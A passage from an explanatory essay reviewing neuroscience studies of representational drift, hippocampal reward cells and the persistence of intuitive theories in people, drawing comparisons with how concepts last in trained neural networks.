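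In the parietal cortex, neurons often gained or lost their preference for one kind of trial, but only 4.7% reversed it. A neuron that reverses its preference pushes a decoder towards the wrong turn, while one that falls silent just stops contributing. An old decoder therefore kept scoring above chance, and did better when it used more neurons. But it got worse with time, while the mice remained nearly perfect. Driscoll and colleagues concluded that high performance probably requires a readout that changes along with the code.

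A readout needs some signal to keep up with a changing neural code. Driscoll and colleagues suggest that practice keeps the readout matched to the code, and that an association the animal stops practising could be lost. Their mice received a reward for every correct turn, and those rewards could have supplied the signal. If so, reward might preserve the link between a distinction and an action without preserving the role of any particular neuron.

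The piriform results are harder to explain with a fixed readout, since the code was drifting towards a pattern unrelated to the original. The readout could change along with the code, or the mouse could identify the odour some other way. The olfactory bulb, which sends input to the piriform cortex, is much steadier. *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb* found fairly stable responses there over months, both in single neurons and in the population. Schoonover and colleagues doubt that the piriform cortex ultimately determines an odour's identity.

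### Cells that respond to reward

Drift would matter less to an agent's goals if the brain set aside particular neurons for reward. Gauthier and Tank (2018), in *A dedicated population for reward coding in the hippocampus*, found some neurons that seem to serve this purpose. The hippocampus is best known for place cells, which are active when an animal is in a particular spot. Mice ran along a virtual track where a drop of water arrived at 366 cm in some blocks of trials and 166 cm in others. When the water's location changed, many place cells stayed active at the same part of the track, and others changed apparently at random. A separate group of cells, 0.8% of those recorded, shifted their activity along with the water.

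Gauthier and Tank then switched mice between two tracks that looked different. Most place cells changed where they were active, but the extra activity near the water came from the same pool of cells on both tracks. Slowing down and licking didn't explain this activity. When mice did both where water had arrived in the previous block, the cells that normally anticipate reward were less than half as active as at the correct place.

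These cells represent reward or the expectation of it. In the diamond example, they would correspond more to the critic's estimate than to shine, which is a property of the stone. The comparisons were within single sessions, so they show that reward cells carry over from one place to another, but not that they last for weeks.

In *Predictive coding of reward in the hippocampus* (2026), Yaghoubi, Kumar and colleagues followed hippocampal cells in seven mice for weeks. The mice saw a white square on one side of a touchscreen, waited a few seconds, and then had to touch the other side to earn a milkshake at the back of the box. The share of cells responding to the reward fell over the sessions, and this decline had little to do with how well the mice performed. Meanwhile, more cells responded to the choice on the screen and the run to the milkshake.

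Some of these were the same cells. Of 225 reward cells that the researchers could track, 47 responded earlier and earlier over the sessions, about four times as many as expected by chance. Of those 47, 28 came to respond so early that they now counted as cells for the choice or the run. These neurons lasted but came to represent something different, the opposite of what happened in the parietal cortex.

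Yaghoubi and colleagues reproduced the shift with a model based on temporal-difference learning, in which an estimate of future reward learns from the error

*δ* = *r* + *γV*(next) − *V*(now).

*V* is the estimated value of a moment in the task, *r* is any reward received, and *γ* sets how much the future counts. At first every *V* is zero, so a reward of 1 produces an error of 1 when it arrives. Once the mouse expects the reward, that error disappears. If *γ* is 0.9, an error of 0.9 now occurs one step earlier, when the mouse enters the moment that predicts the reward. The error keeps moving back, and in the model it shifts the cells' responses with it. With *γ* below 0.1, the responses stayed at the reward. So a learning signal derived from reward can move a code away from the reward and towards whatever predicts it.

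Sosa, Plitt and Giocomo (2025), in *A flexible hippocampal population code for experience relative to reward*, seem to have found the reverse. They moved a hidden reward seven times in two weeks and looked for place cells that kept firing at the same distance from it. The share of place cells that did so rose from 13.7% at the first move to 19.4% at the last, and cells became more likely to stay in this group from one move to the next.

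The two findings conflict less than they appear to. A cell that shifted from firing at the milkshake to firing on the run towards it would leave Yaghoubi and colleagues' reward group, but Sosa and colleagues would still count it if it kept firing at the same new distance from the reward when the reward moved. A reward that keeps moving may also be worth tracking for longer than one that stays in the same place. Even so, Sosa and colleagues found that cells continued to join and leave the group, and they argue for a flexible population instead of a dedicated type of cell. Qian, Li and Magee (2025), in *Mechanisms of experience-dependent place-cell referencing in hippocampal area CA1*, offer a reason why cells can switch between following location and following the goal. Individual neurons received inputs about both, and the balance between these inputs correlated with which one a neuron followed.

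The recording site within the hippocampus may matter too. *Different encoding of reward location in dorsal and intermediate hippocampus* reports that in the dorsal part, the active cells changed with the reward's location, while in the intermediate part, the same cells anticipated reward at several locations. So the same animal could have both a dedicated group of cells and a changing one.

### Does reward make a code more stable?

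The brain's code for position seems to change within minutes when an animal stops expecting a reward. In *Reward expectation extinction restructures and degrades CA1 spatial maps*, Krishnan, Heer and colleagues (2022) let 12 mice run along a virtual track for water, stopped the water for ten minutes, and then restored it. A decoder trained on neural activity from the first laps tracked a mouse's position with an *R*² of 0.95. After the water stopped, the *R*² was still 0.90 while the mouse kept licking in anticipation, but it fell to 0.65 once the licking ceased. The code had depended more on expecting the reward than on receiving it. Inhibiting neurons that release dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from reward, had much the same effect.

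In three mice with enough usable laps, 41% of the original place fields (the spots where particular cells are active) disappeared when the mice stopped expecting water. Half of those came back when the water returned. So losing the expectation suppressed many of these fields without erasing whatever produced them.

Over weeks the evidence is weaker, and some of it supports the opposite conclusion. Schoonover and colleagues paired one odour with an electric shock. Mice kept trying to escape from that odour, yet its neural code drifted by about 1.2 degrees a day, compared with 1.0 for neutral odours, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A shock isn't a reward, but it did make the odour important. Smelling the same odours every day did slow drift, to 0.4 degrees a day, compared with 0.9 for unfamiliar odours. When the daily exposure stopped, the codes for the familiar odours drifted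 as fast as the others.

This resembles the continual renewal in Turner's argument, but no reward was involved, so it fits Lang's view better.

In people, reward may even be associated with more change. *Neural Representations of Reward-Related Memories Shift across Development* (2026) compared activity patterns in the hippocampus during learning and later recall. For items that promised a high reward, people with stronger activity in a dopamine-producing region during learning had less similar patterns between learning and recall. This correlation doesn't show that reward caused the change, but it is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that reward fixes a code in place.

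### When people learn a better theory

None of these animals learned a more accurate replacement for a cue it already used, but people do learn such replacements at school. For example, a child who watches the sun rise and set concludes that it goes round the earth, and later learns that the earth goes round the sun. Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011), in *Ghosts of Theories Past*, asked what happens to the original theory.

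*Scientific knowledge suppresses but does not supplant earlier intuitions*, published in 2012, reports an experiment in which, according to Scientific American, 150 college students judged 200 statements from subjects such as astronomy, evolution and genetics. Half of the statements fitted both science and intuition, and in the other half the two conflicted. Students were slower and less accurate on the conflicting statements. Shtulman and Young, in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, give the example of "bubbles have weight", which people find harder to verify than "bricks have weight".

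Timing the students' answers is like timing an agent's decision when testing it on cut glass. The students usually knew the science, but their delay shows that something still competed with the correct answer, which their answers alone might not have revealed. Faster relearning similarly reveals traces of earlier learning in a network that seems to have forgotten it.

*When do rich and noisy experiences yield one memory representation or two?* (Shtulman, 2026) argues that people hold two separate representations, formed at different times and for different purposes, which compete when a question triggers both. For example, people take longer to judge "The earth orbits the sun," which is true in only one of their two pictures of the solar system, than "The moon orbits the earth," which is true in both. Similar conflicts appear in other fields, including mathematics and reasoning about probability.

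The commentary responds to a rival idea from Dubova and Sloman, who propose that memory can keep far more detail than a concept needs and combine it in a single rich representation. Such a representation could include both the sun's path across the sky and the earth's orbit, and still produce the same delays. If it gives scientific knowledge a weight of 2 and everyday appearances a weight of 1, the right answer scores 3 when the two agree and 1 when they disagree. The logistic curve turns these scores into probabilities of 95% and 73%. If a person answers only after enough evidence has built up, the lower score also leads to a slower answer.

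So the delays show that the early intuition still has influence, but they can't show whether it is stored separately. Shtulman's better argument is that the two pictures lead to different systematic errors and respond to different contexts. This isn't decisive either, because context could also change the weights within a single representation. The dispute may matter less than it seems for an early feature in a network, since the network would still be using shine on either account.

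The intuition that the sun moves could also last because it remains useful after people learn a better concept. The sun still appears to rise every morning, and treating it as a moving object is a good way to decide where to put a garden chair. The intuition could therefore survive without childhood rewards protecting it.

### How far the comparison with networks goes

The geometry of readouts applies to brains and artificial networks alike, so in either a concept can outlast the neurons that carried it.

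The speed and causes of change may differ between brains and trained networks. Researchers don't know of a brain mechanism that calculates how each connection affects an action, as policy gradient does for each weight. Yaghoubi and colleagues' model uses backpropagation, which passes errors back through an artificial network's layers, and they call for more biologically plausible versions. Neural codes may also drift for reasons with no equivalent in a trained network. In *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* (2025), a model reproduces changes like those in the parietal cortex without learning, by varying only how easily each neuron becomes active. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* (2026) attributes part of the drift to changes in how animals take in a stimulus.

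*Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* (2026) describes a proposal by Ratzon and colleagues that drift is partly a slow move towards sparser codes, with fewer neurons active, after performance has stopped improving. This explanation does have a close counterpart in grokking, where weight decay has a similar effect. If this happens in the parietal cortex, the mice were gradually acquiring a sparser code for the same two walls, and the reward they earned at every correct turn did not preserve the old one.
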